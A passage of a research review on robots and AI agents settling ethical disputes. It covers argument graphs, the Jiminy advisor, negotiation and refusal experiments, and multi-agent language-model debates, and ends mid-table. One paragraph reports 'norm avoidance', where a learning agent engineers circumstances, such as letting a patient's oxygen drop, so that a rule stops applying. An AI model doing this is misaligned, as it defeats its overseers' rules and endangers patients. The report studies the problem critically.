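U and L attack each other, and each defends itself by attacking back. The graph therefore has two preferred extensions, one containing B and U and the other containing B and L. The nurse and the robot agree that patient one should not get the drug, but each can consistently keep their own view about the other five. A more cautious method, the grounded extension, accepts only what follows from unattacked arguments, so it would accept B and leave U and L undecided.

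More reasons of the same kind do not break the tie. The nurse can say that lotteries ignore suffering and the robot can reply that rankings ignore equality, but each can counter any new argument the other makes. The tie breaks only if one side's case depends on something the other can disprove. If the robot favored LOTTERY because nobody could tell which patients were sickest, a medical examination could disprove its reason. But the nurse and the robot already agree about who is sickest, so they cannot settle their disagreement this way.

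### Giving arguments weights

Some programs avoid ties by giving each argument a strength between 0 and 1. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for a robot that tests how frail older people are. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the person taking it may disagree about whether to repeat it.

Both options start at a strength of 0.5. For each option, the robot adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments and subtracts those of the attacking arguments to get a number E. It then moves the option's strength this fraction of the way towards 1 if E is positive, or towards 0 if E is negative:

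E² / (1 + E²)

In one example, the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating failed tests, and the person taking them gives one reason against it, which is that they are short of time. Each reason has a strength of 0.5, so E for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the fraction is 0.2. The strength of repeating rises to 0.6 and that of not repeating falls to 0.4. Then the person loses their balance, which activates an argument about the risk of falling, with a strength of 0.6. E falls to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which lowers repeating to 0.495 and raises not repeating to 0.505, so the robot stops repeating tests.

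The method handles new facts well but clashes of values less convincingly. If the nurse and the robot each have one argument of equal strength, URGENCY and LOTTERY tie at 0.5. If the nurse gives two reasons and the robot one, URGENCY wins by 0.6 to 0.4, as in the frailty test. The nurse could therefore win by splitting one reason into two. The strengths assigned to the arguments matter just as much. In another example from Civit and colleagues, a busy caregiver's worry about the queue (0.9) outweighs the other person's wish for an accurate result (0.7). Civit and colleagues note that giving caregivers' arguments more weight because of their expertise could put the care recipient's autonomy at risk.

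Civit and colleagues also counted how often the robot would face a tie if every argument had a starting strength of 0.5. When the caregiver wanted to repeat the test and the other person did not, 3.4% of the 262,144 possible combinations of arguments produced a tie. Without the arguments about falling, the share rose to 11.3%, so many ties were resolved by what the robot had observed rather than by the reasons people gave. The remaining ties need another rule, such as asking the users for more information. Health professionals and care recipients helped choose the arguments, but Civit and colleagues did not test the robot's decisions with users.

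### The Jiminy advisor

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) describe a program that uses argument graphs to handle ethical disputes. It advises a device when stakeholders such as its maker, its users and lawmakers disagree about what it should do. They reject majority voting on moral questions and do not want any stakeholder, even the law, to come first in every situation.

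The stakeholders cannot answer questions when a decision is needed, so each supplies rules in advance. A rule may state a duty, permit an exception to a duty, or classify a situation, such as by counting a signature as a contract. The program applies these rules to the known facts, and each chain of rules that leads to a conclusion is an argument. Permissions and classifications defeat the duties they conflict with, while two conflicting duties normally attack each other and neither has priority.

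The following rules are invented to show how the method applies to the medicine example. Patient one is still allergic to the drug, and patient two, the sickest of the others, has an oxygen level of 88%.

| Stakeholder | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | When doses run short, choose by need | Duty |
| Nurse | The sickest patient must get a dose | Duty |
| Robot's maker | When doses run short, draw lots | Duty |
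| Robot's maker | Give nobody a drug they are allergic to | Duty |
| Robot's maker | In an emergency, the robot may skip the lottery | Permission |
| Doctor | A patient with an allergy may go without the drug | Permission |
| Doctor | An oxygen level below 90% counts as an emergency | Classification |

The program first checks whether the stakeholders' separate conclusions conflict. Here they conflict twice. The nurse's rules require a dose for patient one, which the maker's rules forbid. The nurse's rules also require choosing by need, while the maker's require a lottery.

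The program first puts everyone's arguments into one graph. The doctor's permission defeats the nurse's duty to treat patient one, so the maker's rule against giving the drug stands, which settles that dispute. The dispute about the lottery remains. The maker allows an exception in an emergency but has not defined what counts as an emergency. The doctor has defined this but has no rule about lotteries.

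In the second step, the program can combine rules from several stakeholders in one argument. Patient two's oxygen level counts as an emergency by the doctor's definition, and the maker's rules let the robot skip the lottery in an emergency. Together, these rules form an argument that defeats the duty to draw lots. The only duty left on that question is to choose by need, so the program recommends giving the doses to patients two to five.

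If patient two's oxygen level is instead 95%, there is no emergency, so the new argument no longer applies and the duties to choose by need and to draw lots tie again. The program takes the third step only if they tie, using rules about whose view takes priority in a given context. One rule might be "when the doctor is away, the nurse's rules take priority over the maker's". The program would then ignore the attack of the maker's argument on the nurse's, and URGENCY would win. If the rule favoured the maker, LOTTERY would win.

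The third step settles the disagreement by precedence rather than persuasion, because nobody has found a flaw in the argument for a lottery or given the maker a reason to abandon it. The second step is closer to persuasion because it derives a conclusion from rules that the stakeholders supplied, but nobody asks them whether they accept the result.

### When combining rules helps and when it does not

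Liao and colleagues give the example of a smart speaker that overhears evidence of a threat to many lives. The user's rules require it to protect privacy and to report such threats. The maker's rules require it to collect data about the threat without permission, and the law's rules require it to comply with the law. After the first step, the two remaining positions are to collect the data and report the threat, or to protect privacy.

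The second step makes this worse by increasing the number of acceptable positions from two to three. Under the maker's rules, a company registered in Norway does business there, and under the law's rules, a company that does business in Norway must obey the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Together, these rules create a new duty to obey the GDPR, which conflicts with collecting data without permission. When Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR rule with a permission not to protect privacy, the only acceptable position after the second step is to comply with the law and report the threat.

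In the original version, the third step settles the disagreement by ranking the law above the maker and, because lives are at risk, above the user. The speaker should then comply with the law, obey the GDPR and report the threat, but not protect its user's privacy. This seems odd, since the GDPR is a privacy law. It happens because the example lists protecting privacy as incompatible with complying with the law, but not with obeying the GDPR. The program takes this list as given, so a mistake in it can change the program's advice.

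Ranking permissions above duties also favours whoever writes the exceptions. If the maker added the rule "the robot may disregard need", it would defeat the nurse's duty in the first step, however good the nurse's reasons were. A third-step rule in the nurse's favour could not reverse this, because third-step rules only change priorities between arguments of the same type. If the nurse responded with a permission to skip the lottery, both duties would be defeated and the program would give no advice on how to choose. To protect against one-sided rules, Liao and colleagues let stakeholders see each other's rules and object to them.

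### Who writes the rules of precedence

Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied the rules for the third step and that the right source depends on the setting, but they do not say who should write them. In a care home, the rules could come from the manager, the doctor, a regulator or a committee that includes residents. If the robot's maker also supplied the advisor, the maker could end up ranking itself above the nurse.

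The program's one safeguard against this is that a stakeholder cannot use its own contested classification to trigger a rule in its own favour. Suppose the nurse's rules take priority in an emergency, and the nurse classifies an oxygen level of 95% as an emergency. If the doctor's rules defeat that classification, the nurse's priority never takes effect. The safeguard stops a stakeholder from seizing control in a particular case, but it does not make the rule of precedence fair.

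Joyce describes three standard ways that lawyers rank conflicting rules. They prefer the rule from the higher authority, the more recent rule, or the more specific one. Under the last principle, a rule to eat asparagus with your fingers overrides a general rule against eating with your fingers. But these principles can conflict. The maker's rule might apply specifically to this drug, while the nurse's might be more recent, so somebody still has to decide which principle to use.

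The third step can also fail, for example if no rule of precedence fits the situation. Liao and colleagues suggest that the program could then leave the device free to choose, or give it one group of duties that do not conflict with each other. In an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, they add that designers could set final defaults for such cases, which would be fallback rules in the sense used here.

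The three steps at least show how the program reached its advice. If it recommends URGENCY, it can report whether it did so because of the doctor's definition of an emergency or because of a rule that put the nurse first. A patient's family could challenge the definition with medical evidence, but they would have to take a complaint about the ranking to whoever wrote it. Because each step adds arguments or attacks, the number of positions to check can grow exponentially. Liao and colleagues suggest that a device with little time, such as a self-driving car, could use the best advice available at its deadline. They illustrate the method with worked examples and prove some of its formal properties, but do not report testing it on a device or with real stakeholders.

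### From calculation to dialogue

Jiminy calculates the outcome of an argument without any debate taking place. The University of Luxembourg wants to add a debate with a system called Dialogue Jiminy, which it describes in *A DJ for Machine Ethics*. In this project (DJ4ME), funded from 2025 to 2028, each stakeholder would have a software representative that tries to persuade the others and chooses which of the stakeholder's rules to use. The work plan, in DJ4ME's *Organization*, includes language models that turn people's informal rules into formal ones and explain decisions in plain English. The researchers plan to test the system on self-driving cars and food recommendations. In April 2026, the project's list of publications contained only the 2023 paper on Jiminy.

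A dialogue could come closer to persuasion, but it also makes strategy important. A representative that decides when to reveal an argument might win because it argues more skilfully, and a large company could probably afford a better representative than a care-home resident could. The project's plans include studying such strategies.

Using language models to collect the arguments brings another risk. Mirsky and colleagues point out that the formal guarantees of an argument graph hold only if its arguments are accurate and complete. If a model summarising the nurse's notes left out the allergy, B would be missing from the graph, and the program would validly conclude from the remaining arguments that patient one should get a dose. Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommend keeping links to the evidence and letting people correct the premises.

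Jiminy also often struggles in large settings where the consequences of an action are unclear, a limit that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) addresses. In Alcaraz's design, an agent learns by trial and error while advisers that use argument graphs judge whether it has broken any stakeholder's rules. The work revealed that an agent can learn to get around a rule, for instance by creating circumstances in which the rule no longer applies. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A robot allowed to skip the lottery in an emergency could learn to create one by letting a patient's oxygen level fall below 90%. An argument graph alone would not reveal this, because the emergency would be real and the exception would apply.

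### People who argue with a robot

Experiments with people have tested simpler disagreements. Azhar and Sklar (2016), in *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, had 60 people play a treasure-hunt game with two robots. Each robot searched an arena for objects, and the team earned points for finding and correctly identifying them. Each person supervised one robot, which obeyed their commands, and collaborated with the other, which acted only after the two had agreed on what it would do.

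The robot and the person exchanged structured messages, rather than conversing freely, to reach agreement. The robot kept a record of its own beliefs and of everything the person had told it, and it could assert only what this record supported. A program called ArgTrust searched for evidence for and against a conclusion, then accepted it, rejected it or left it undecided. The robot looked for conflicts between its conclusion and the person's, and between either side's conclusion and the other's premises. This helped it find the source of a disagreement, such as different beliefs about where an object was.

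Teams performed significantly better when they shared decisions, and people clearly preferred working that way. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from argument, because the collaborating robot, unlike the other, both had a say in each decision and exchanged reasons. A robot that shared its information and had a vote, but gave no reasons, might have done nearly as well. Azhar and Sklar also assumed that people told the truth, which they recognise as a limitation outside the laboratory.

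These dialogues concerned facts and plans, not ethics. The person and the robot both wanted as many points as possible, and each had abilities the other lacked. People are better at telling similar objects apart, for example, while robots are better at mapping a room and planning a route. When they disagreed, exchanging evidence could show which of them was mistaken, and both gained from finding out. A nurse and a robot could use the same kind of dialogue to check an allergy record. But a nurse who gives in to an argument for LOTTERY must accept that the sickest patient able to take the drug may go without it, whereas a player who accepts the robot's evidence about where to search gives up nothing of value.

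## How people respond when a robot disagrees or refuses

People respond differently to a program when its goals conflict with theirs. In *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021), 16 computer science students negotiated with such a program over access to hospital records. The students exchanged real offers with it through a website, but they played assigned roles and no robot took part.

### Negotiating rules with a program

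Each student represented a government agency that put national security ahead of patients' privacy. The program, Nova, represented a hospital with the opposite priorities. Each offer was a rule about who may or may not do something, and on what condition. In a sample negotiation, the agency asks for unrestricted access to patients' records for all its staff, and the hospital responds with a ban. The agency then limits its request to patients involved in a national security case. The hospital accepts that condition but allows only a particular officer to have access.

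Nova ranks possible rules by the hospital's values, starts with the highest-ranked ones, and lowers its demands as the deadline approaches. When several offers are equally good for the hospital, it picks the one most similar to the student's last offer. Each student also negotiated with a simpler program, which conceded one step per turn regardless of the time left and chose at random among equally ranked offers.

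Seven students had the difficult goal of getting unrestricted access. The other nine had the easier goal of getting access for a single officer who could show that a security case existed.

| | Difficult goal: Nova | Difficult goal: simpler program | Easier goal: Nova | Easier goal: simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.7 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
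| Student's rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Collaboration (1–7) | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| "Negotiated in a way that made sense" (1–7) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

On average, Nova reached agreements faster and with higher joint scores, but both differences could be due to chance. Only the three differences in students' ratings under the easier goal were statistically significant. Aydoğan and colleagues still conclude that Nova reached better agreements faster.

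"Better" here refers only to the joint score, which is the average of the two sides' scores. The students' score depends on how closely the agreement matched the ranking in their instructions, not on whether they thought the rule was right. Three students in each group failed to agree with the simpler program. If those failures counted as zero, the agreements that students did reach with it averaged about 0.49 for the difficult goal and 0.50 for the easier one, almost the same as Nova's scores. Nova's advantage therefore seems to have come from avoiding deadlock rather than finding better terms.

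Negotiations with the simpler program often lasted 10 to 15 rounds, alternating between permissions and bans, and ended in a ban or no agreement. Most negotiations with Nova ended in some form of permission. One student negotiated for five more rounds after Nova first offered access. Aydoğan and colleagues noticed that longer negotiations like this one produced more precise rules about who could see the records and when.

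### Which reason a robot should give

In Nova, every rejection came with a new offer, so the student always learned something about what the hospital might accept. A robot that refuses without making a new offer reveals less. If the nurse-robot in the medicine example responds to URGENCY with "I cannot do that", the nurse may not know whether the robot's rules forbid the plan or its arm cannot reach the cupboard.

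Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied requests that a robot could refuse because they were wrong or because they were too difficult. They showed 97 Americans online videos in which a person asks a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants had already learned that the robot would find pushing somewhat challenging and throwing nearly impossible. Each participant watched three of the nine requests. For each request, they saw four refusals and chose the one they preferred.

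| Reason in the refusal | Choices out of 291 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 | 45% |
| Moral reason and lack of ability | 126 | 43% |
| Lack of ability only | 13 | 4% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |

Participants wanted a moral reason 89% of the time, but were almost evenly divided over whether the robot should also mention its limited ability. Their preferences hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the action. Some thought mentioning ability weakened the moral point. As one wrote, the robot's skill at throwing "should not be the decisive factor" in whether it throws liquid at people. Others wanted to know what the robot could do, or expected the person to stop asking after hearing that the action was impossible.

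A robot that refuses only on grounds of ability can also mislead the other side. The person may think the robot would comply if somebody removed the practical obstacle, and so look for a stronger robot instead of a different plan. If the robot gives a moral reason, such as "my rules require some random choice", the nurse can infer that MIXED might be acceptable. This advantage is an inference, because the participants only chose between finished replies and never had to continue the conversation.

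The requests were also easy to see as wrong. Most participants thought even throwing an empty cup at Gabbie was wrong, and the three requests involving an empty cup received an average wrongness rating of 4.7 out of 7. A nurse who believes in treating the sickest first might be less receptive to the robot's moral explanation.

### How forceful a refusal should be

The wording of a refusal matters as well as the reason. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, showed 200 online participants short videos of a robot working with two colleagues, Sam and Riley. When Sam leaves the room, Riley asks the robot to do something improper. The requests range from playing a harmless prank on Sam to tampering with the codes that Sam and Riley use to collect their pay. Each participant saw four requests and four styles of reply, and rated the replies on seven-point scales.

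| Style of reply | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal, with apologies or references to rules | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Informal and friendly | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Indirect hint | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants thought the two direct styles were more effective than the friendly reply or the hint. They considered the formal reply the most appropriate, but also too polite for the seriousness of the requests. The blunt reply came closest to matching that seriousness. A care home may therefore have to choose between a refusal that matches the seriousness of a request and one that staff find appropriate.

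Mott and colleagues recommend that robots reply more harshly to worse requests but always speak directly. One participant complained that a robot's hint did not make clear whether the answer was yes or no. In a negotiation, a nurse who mistakes a refusal for agreement could leave the room believing that the robot will deliver the doses.

The online video experiment repeated an earlier one by Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in which 31 students at an engineering university watched the same scenario in person with a real robot. The larger online group gave similar results. In the earlier experiment the preference for direct replies was stronger for some requests than for others, but online it held for all of them. In both experiments, participants judged how a robot treated somebody else, and they might find a blunt reply harder to accept if they were the ones being rebuked.

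Many online participants wanted more context before judging the robot. One thought a politer reply would suit Riley's first offence and a harsher one a repeat offender. Others asked whether the robot had authority over the team or would report Riley. The same reply may sound firm from a supervisor but insolent from a subordinate, so a robot that can change its role, as Frasheri and colleagues propose for Caesar, might also need to change its tone.

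### When a refusal increases trust

In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) asked whether people trust a robot more if it disobeys for a good reason. They gave 55 volunteers from two US naval centres a written story about two warehouse robots. Both robots obey an ordinary order to move a pallet. A remote worker then tells them to put another pallet where it would block an emergency exit. One robot obeys. The other apologises, explains that blocking the exit would violate safety regulations, and leaves the pallet where it is.

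The volunteers rated the refusing robot's trustworthiness at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for the obedient one. They were also more willing to rely on it, averaging 4.38 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale, and this difference was especially large when they imagined facing a very hard task. But they considered the refusing robot less predictable, and although they trusted it more, they wanted a way to monitor its decisions about as much as they did for the obedient robot.

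Briggs and Wasylyshyn present this as a disagreement about facts. The refusing robot assumes that the worker would withdraw the order if they knew about the exit. In the medicine example, the nurse already knows everything the robot knows. Briggs and Wasylyshyn also describe a 2023 study in which Malle and Phillips found that people's trust in a robot depended on whether its decision matched their own moral view. A robot that refuses URGENCY may therefore gain the trust of people who favour lotteries and lose the nurse's.

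The refusing robot was also right, and it refused only once. Briggs and Wasylyshyn expect that a robot could lose the extra trust if it misses real hazards or refuses harmless orders, and they are collecting data on such mistakes.

### Whether an alternative restarts the negotiation

The warehouse robot explained its refusal but did not suggest another place for the pallet. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) examined refusals that include an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai created the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation for training and testing programs that must decide when to refuse. To calibrate it, they had 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, read ten short stories about risky requests. In one story, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate too heavy for it. The robot lifts the crate anyway, expresses concern that somebody could get hurt, or says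 that it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly.

Readers rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 out of 7 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern for people's safety, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative. They considered the refusal with an alternative the safest. Readers did not rate a plain refusal, so the ratings cannot show how much the alternative added.

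When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed a program's ability to ask clarifying questions and propose alternatives in the simulation, the share of risky commands that led to harm because the program complied rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The program also became much worse at identifying which commands to refuse. Because they removed both abilities together, some of the damage may have come from losing the questions, which had reduced the program's uncertainty about risk. The simulation also used equations in place of people who could consider the alternative and make another proposal.

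A refusal with an alternative is a counter-offer, so it gives the other person something to accept or change. The refusal experiments do not show whether people do either, because nobody in them could reply. The Nova experiment provides more direct evidence: both of its programs responded to rejected offers with new ones, yet 6 of the 16 negotiations with the simpler program still failed. A counter-offer can therefore keep a negotiation going without bringing it closer to agreement. Nova may have done better because it kept its offers close to the student's last one, but it also timed its concessions differently, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

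Some alternatives are also easier to accept than others. Using the dolly still gets the crate moved, which is what the supervisor wanted. If the nurse-robot refuses URGENCY but offers MIXED, the nurse must give up guaranteed treatment for the third and fourth sickest patients. With the scores used earlier for the medicine example, the nurse would lose 2 of 9 points by accepting MIXED, while the robot would lose 4 of its 6 by accepting URGENCY. Under Zeuthen's rule, the nurse would therefore accept at once, but a nurse who does not think in points might still refuse.

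### When the patient refuses

Patients also have the right to refuse any treatment under the international code of ethics for nurses, as *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) describes it, although a nurse must consider whether an impairment affects their ability to decide. In the medicine example, a patient who refuses frees a dose for someone else. The conflict is harder to resolve when no one else needs the drug and the patient's own health is at risk.

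In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), a University of Helsinki study, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues first interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine Finnish care homes. An interviewer read each resident a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient. The most common reactions were aversion and fear. Many residents cared so much about the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who needed the most care reacted somewhat less strongly and supposed they would get used to anything.

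When the interviewer asked the residents to imagine a human nurse instead, some found this worse because a human would knowingly override the patient. Many others thought they could at least ask a human for reasons or sympathy. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could check with the doctor what the order meant. The residents saw the robot as a "cold machine" with which they could not negotiate. They were firm that the robot was not responsible for what it did, and two thirds blamed the doctor or the programmer.

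Laakasuo and colleagues then tested the same conflict in experiments with written stories. A doctor orders a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine. The patient refuses, and the nurse has information suggesting that the medicine is helpful but not absolutely necessary. The nurse, either a human or a robot, then forces the patient to take it or respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the decision on a seven-point scale.

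| Participants | Extra detail in the story | How much lower people rated forced medication by a robot than by a human |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | None | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Nurse is competent | 0.58 |
| | Nurse is incompetent | 0.68 |
| 267 library visitors | Patient is alive the next day | 0.56 |
| | Patient dies the next day | 0.70 |

A further online experiment with 500 people showed the same pattern, whether the doctor giving the order was a human or an AI. In most versions, participants rated a robot about as highly as a human when it respected the patient's refusal. They approved most strongly when a robot nurse disobeyed an AI doctor. Similarly, Malle and colleagues found in 2019 that people blamed a military AI less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile strike.

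Participants in these experiments on average preferred both human and robot nurses to respect the patient's wishes, but the preference was stronger for robots. There were exceptions, such as a human nurse whom the story described as incompetent. Participants approved more of that nurse when the nurse followed the doctor's order. The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?* puts the difference more strongly, saying that people accept a human nurse who overrules a patient but do not extend this trust to robots.

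Participants also judged the nurse's decision more harshly if the patient died the next day, even though the story did not say the decision caused the death. This tendency could distort a care home's review after a death, because staff may condemn a decision they would have approved if the patient had lived.

In the stories, respecting the patient always meant disobeying the doctor, so the ratings combine people's views about patients' rights with their views about obedience. The medicine was also not essential, so the results do not show what people would want a robot to do if the patient would die without the medicine. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier research by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's judgments varied with the patient's illness and with whether the robot repeated its request or used force.

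### The trade-off between warmth and competence

Soares and colleagues used a milder version of the conflict. Their 524 participants, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, read about Lena, either a human nurse or a nursing robot, who visits a patient at home. The patient is physically ill but has no cognitive problem, and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then either respects the patient's decision or says she does not accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine. The story ends there, without any physical force.

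Participants rated Lena on seven-point scales:

| | Respects the refusal | Insists on the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Respecting the refusal raised Lena's ratings by about 1.5 points for warmth but lowered them by about 0.3 for competence and trustworthiness. Whether Lena respected the refusal explained about a quarter of the variation in warmth ratings, but less than 2% of the variation in each of the other two. A designer who cares only about how people see the robot would probably have it respect the refusal.

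People may put more trust in an agent that seems to protect someone's health or safety, even when it goes against another person's wishes. This could reconcile the small loss of trust with the warehouse story, in which people trusted the robot that said no. But participants also judged insisting on the medicine less morally acceptable, so they distinguished between trusting an agent and thinking it was right.

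When Lena described the benefits of the medicine, participants trusted her more if she then insisted (5.54) than if she gave way (5.01). When she described the harm of not taking it, her decision made no difference to their trust. Which explanation she gave had no clear effect on the other ratings.

Unlike Laakasuo and colleagues, Soares and colleagues found that people judged the robot's decision to insist no less acceptable than the human's. The difference may come from the lack of physical force, but the two teams also used different stories and recruited people in different countries. But participants held the human, Lena, more responsible than the robot, with average ratings of 4.44 and 3.30. If a home hands such decisions to a robot, fewer people there could feel that anyone has to answer for them.

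Both sets of stories offer only two endings. A real nurse could ask why the patient finds the medicine unpleasant, offer it in another form or come back later. If the patient wants the benefit but dislikes the taste, the nurse and patient do not yet disagree about ethics, and a practical change might solve the problem. Soares and colleagues recommend trying to understand what the patient means by refusing, but they did not test a robot that does this. Their participants were mostly healthy, and only 11.5% had ever needed care at home, so the ratings come mainly from people who were not in the patient's position.

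### How a robot can influence people's moral views

Robots may change how people judge right and wrong. Hanson and colleagues cite work by Jackson and Williams, who argue that robots able to speak can unintentionally weaken people's moral norms. For example, if a robot refuses to throw coffee at Gabbie only because its aim is poor, its reply may suggest that throwing coffee at her would otherwise be acceptable. Some of Hanson and colleagues' participants wanted robots to strengthen moral norms instead, and preferred the robot to say clearly that the request was wrong.

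That may be harmless when nearly everyone agrees, as with hot coffee. It is more troubling when the robot takes a side in a real ethical dispute. If a manufacturer sells the same nurse-robot to hundreds of homes and it tells every nurse that ranking patients by need is wrong, the robot could move opinion towards lotteries without anyone debating the question. One participant in Mott and colleagues' study wanted to know who had written the robot's code, in case its replies reflected the programmers' biases.

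Greater trust could increase this influence. Kuzmenko and Shvai's benchmark penalises a program when simulated people trust it too little or too much, with a target of about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The target is the average trust that readers reported across all the stories, including those in which the robot obeyed a dangerous order, so it does not show how much trust a robot deserves. The trained programs exceeded the target, with average trust reaching 0.94 or more in tests with the kinds of simulated people used in training.

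None of these experiments measured whether a robot changed anyone's moral views. To find out, researchers could ask nurses to choose between URGENCY, LOTTERY and MIXED, have them discuss the choice with a robot, and ask them again in private a few weeks later. A comparison group could hear the same arguments from a colleague. If the first group moved further towards the robot's position than the comparison group moved towards the colleague's, the arguments alone could not explain the difference. A nurse's agreement with a robot would then be weaker evidence that the nurse had found its reasons convincing.

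## When groups of language-model agents agree, and what their agreement shows

A robot that runs on a language model may have to discuss the doses with other such robots, or with programs that represent the doctor, the pharmacy or a patient's family. Researchers have begun to test such discussions by giving several language-model agents different roles and asking them to settle a moral question. These tests are relevant to the care home because the robot would also take part by reading the other parties' messages and generating a reply. If agents in a test give way to whichever one speaks first, robots on a ward may do the same.

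The stakeholders in these tests, however, are all language models instructed to speak for nurses, patients or relatives, and they lose nothing by accepting a bad plan. Their agreement shows how the models behave as a group, but not whether the people they represent would agree. Cooper and Velásquez (2026) warn in *Narration-of-Thought* that such convergence "is not stakeholder consent".

### A moderated debate, round by round

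Cooper and Velásquez use three agents. One speaks for the person who must formally decide, one for the person the decision affects most, and one for a third party. A fourth language model acts as moderator. The full procedure has five rounds:

- Round 0: Each agent writes an opening statement in the first person. It describes who is deciding, who else has something at stake, what each option would lead to at least two steps ahead and what remains uncertain, and then commits to a decision.
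- Round 1: The agents answer one another's statements.
- Round 2: Each agent restates its final position.
- Round 3: The moderator combines the three positions into one proposal. Each agent accepts it, accepts it with a modification, or rejects it.
- Round 4: The moderator rewrites the proposal to deal with all the requested modifications. Each agent can now only accept or reject it.

Cooper and Velásquez developed this design in stages and measured how often all three agents agreed at each stage. They used five dilemmas and ran the agents on two models, with ten debates for each combination of dilemma and model, or 100 in all.

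| Design | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Debate with a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Debate with new options allowed and a moderator who can point out a synthesis | 9% |
| Agents respond to the moderator's synthesis and may ask for changes | 0% |
| Agents vote yes or no on a revised proposal | 95% |

Letting the agents propose new options made little difference. They proposed new actions in 73% of their final statements, and a coherent synthesis emerged in 82% of the debates, but the agents rarely settled on it on their own. When the moderator asked them to respond to the synthesis, no agent rejected it, but full consensus still fell to zero because each agent wanted a different change.

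The 95% covers only the 82 debates that produced a synthesis to vote on. All three agents accepted the synthesis in 78 of them, which is 78% of the 100 debates that Cooper and Velásquez had planned. The missing debates matter here because one of the five dilemmas concerns hospital allocation. When the small model GPT-5.4-nano played the agents, six of the ten debates on that dilemma never produced a synthesis, more than for any other dilemma. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-4o-mini as moderator, all ten ended in consensus. Across all five dilemmas, however, changing the moderator made no clear difference.

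Results on other dilemmas varied widely. In 60 debates about everyday problems, 22 groups agreed before the final vote, and 35 of the other 38 agreed in that vote. Cooper and Velásquez report this as 100% convergence, although only 57 of the 60 groups agreed. In a later test on 30 new dilemmas, only 52% of debates ended in full consensus. Agents given the ordinary instruction to think step by step reached full consensus in 63% of debates, so the five-part opening statement does not seem to cause the agreement.

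### What the final vote measured

Between the third round and the fourth, the moderator put the agents' requests into the proposal, and the agents lost the option of asking for more. Cooper and Velásquez take the acceptances as evidence that agents revise their positions when a moderator meets their objections. The votes support a weaker conclusion, because every agent had already accepted the first synthesis in some form in the third round. If the moderator had put that synthesis to a yes-or-no vote, the same agents might have passed it, and consensus could have risen from 0% to nearly 100% without any change to the proposal.

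Two further tests would separate the effects. The agents could vote yes or no on the first synthesis, or respond to the revised proposal with the option to amend it still open. Cooper and Velásquez report neither test. The form of the question can also affect answers by itself. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions into yes-or-no form significantly changed models' answers across tasks, models and three languages, but it is unclear which way this would have pushed the agents' votes.

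Some of the jump probably reflects real concessions. The revised proposals dealt with 2.98 of the three requests on average, so each agent had to accept two other agents' changes along with its own. Getting its own change did not require an agent to change its mind, but accepting the others may have meant giving something up if the requests conflicted.

In the medicine example, suppose one agent will accept MIXED if staff check the untreated patients every hour, another if the home tells families how the draw works, and a third if the untreated patients come first at the next delivery. A moderator can put all three requests into one plan without anyone giving up a principle. But no plan can both guarantee doses to the four sickest patients and give all six an equal chance. The four rejections among the 246 final votes came from incompatible demands like these. They occurred in a case about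 a whistleblower at a drug company, where a senior colleague stood to lose, and in a case about an engineer of self-driving cars, where a future pedestrian stood to lose.

A moderator could also hide such a conflict with vague wording. All the agents might accept a plan to "distribute the doses fairly, with due regard to need", and the nurse would still not know which patients to treat. A final vote therefore shows little about how the agents would allocate the medicine unless the proposal names the patients or the exact method of choosing them.

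### Speaking at once or in turn

The order in which agents speak can change both how often they agree and what they agree on. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) selected the 1,000 disputes that had most divided readers of an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash debated each dispute in pairs for up to four rounds, choosing from five verdicts. The researchers instructed the models to put finding the correct verdict first and not to change their verdict merely to agree.

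In one version, both models gave their verdicts at the same time and then read each other's reasons before the next round. They agreed immediately in 53% to 66% of the disputes.

| Pair | Still divided after four rounds | How often each model changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
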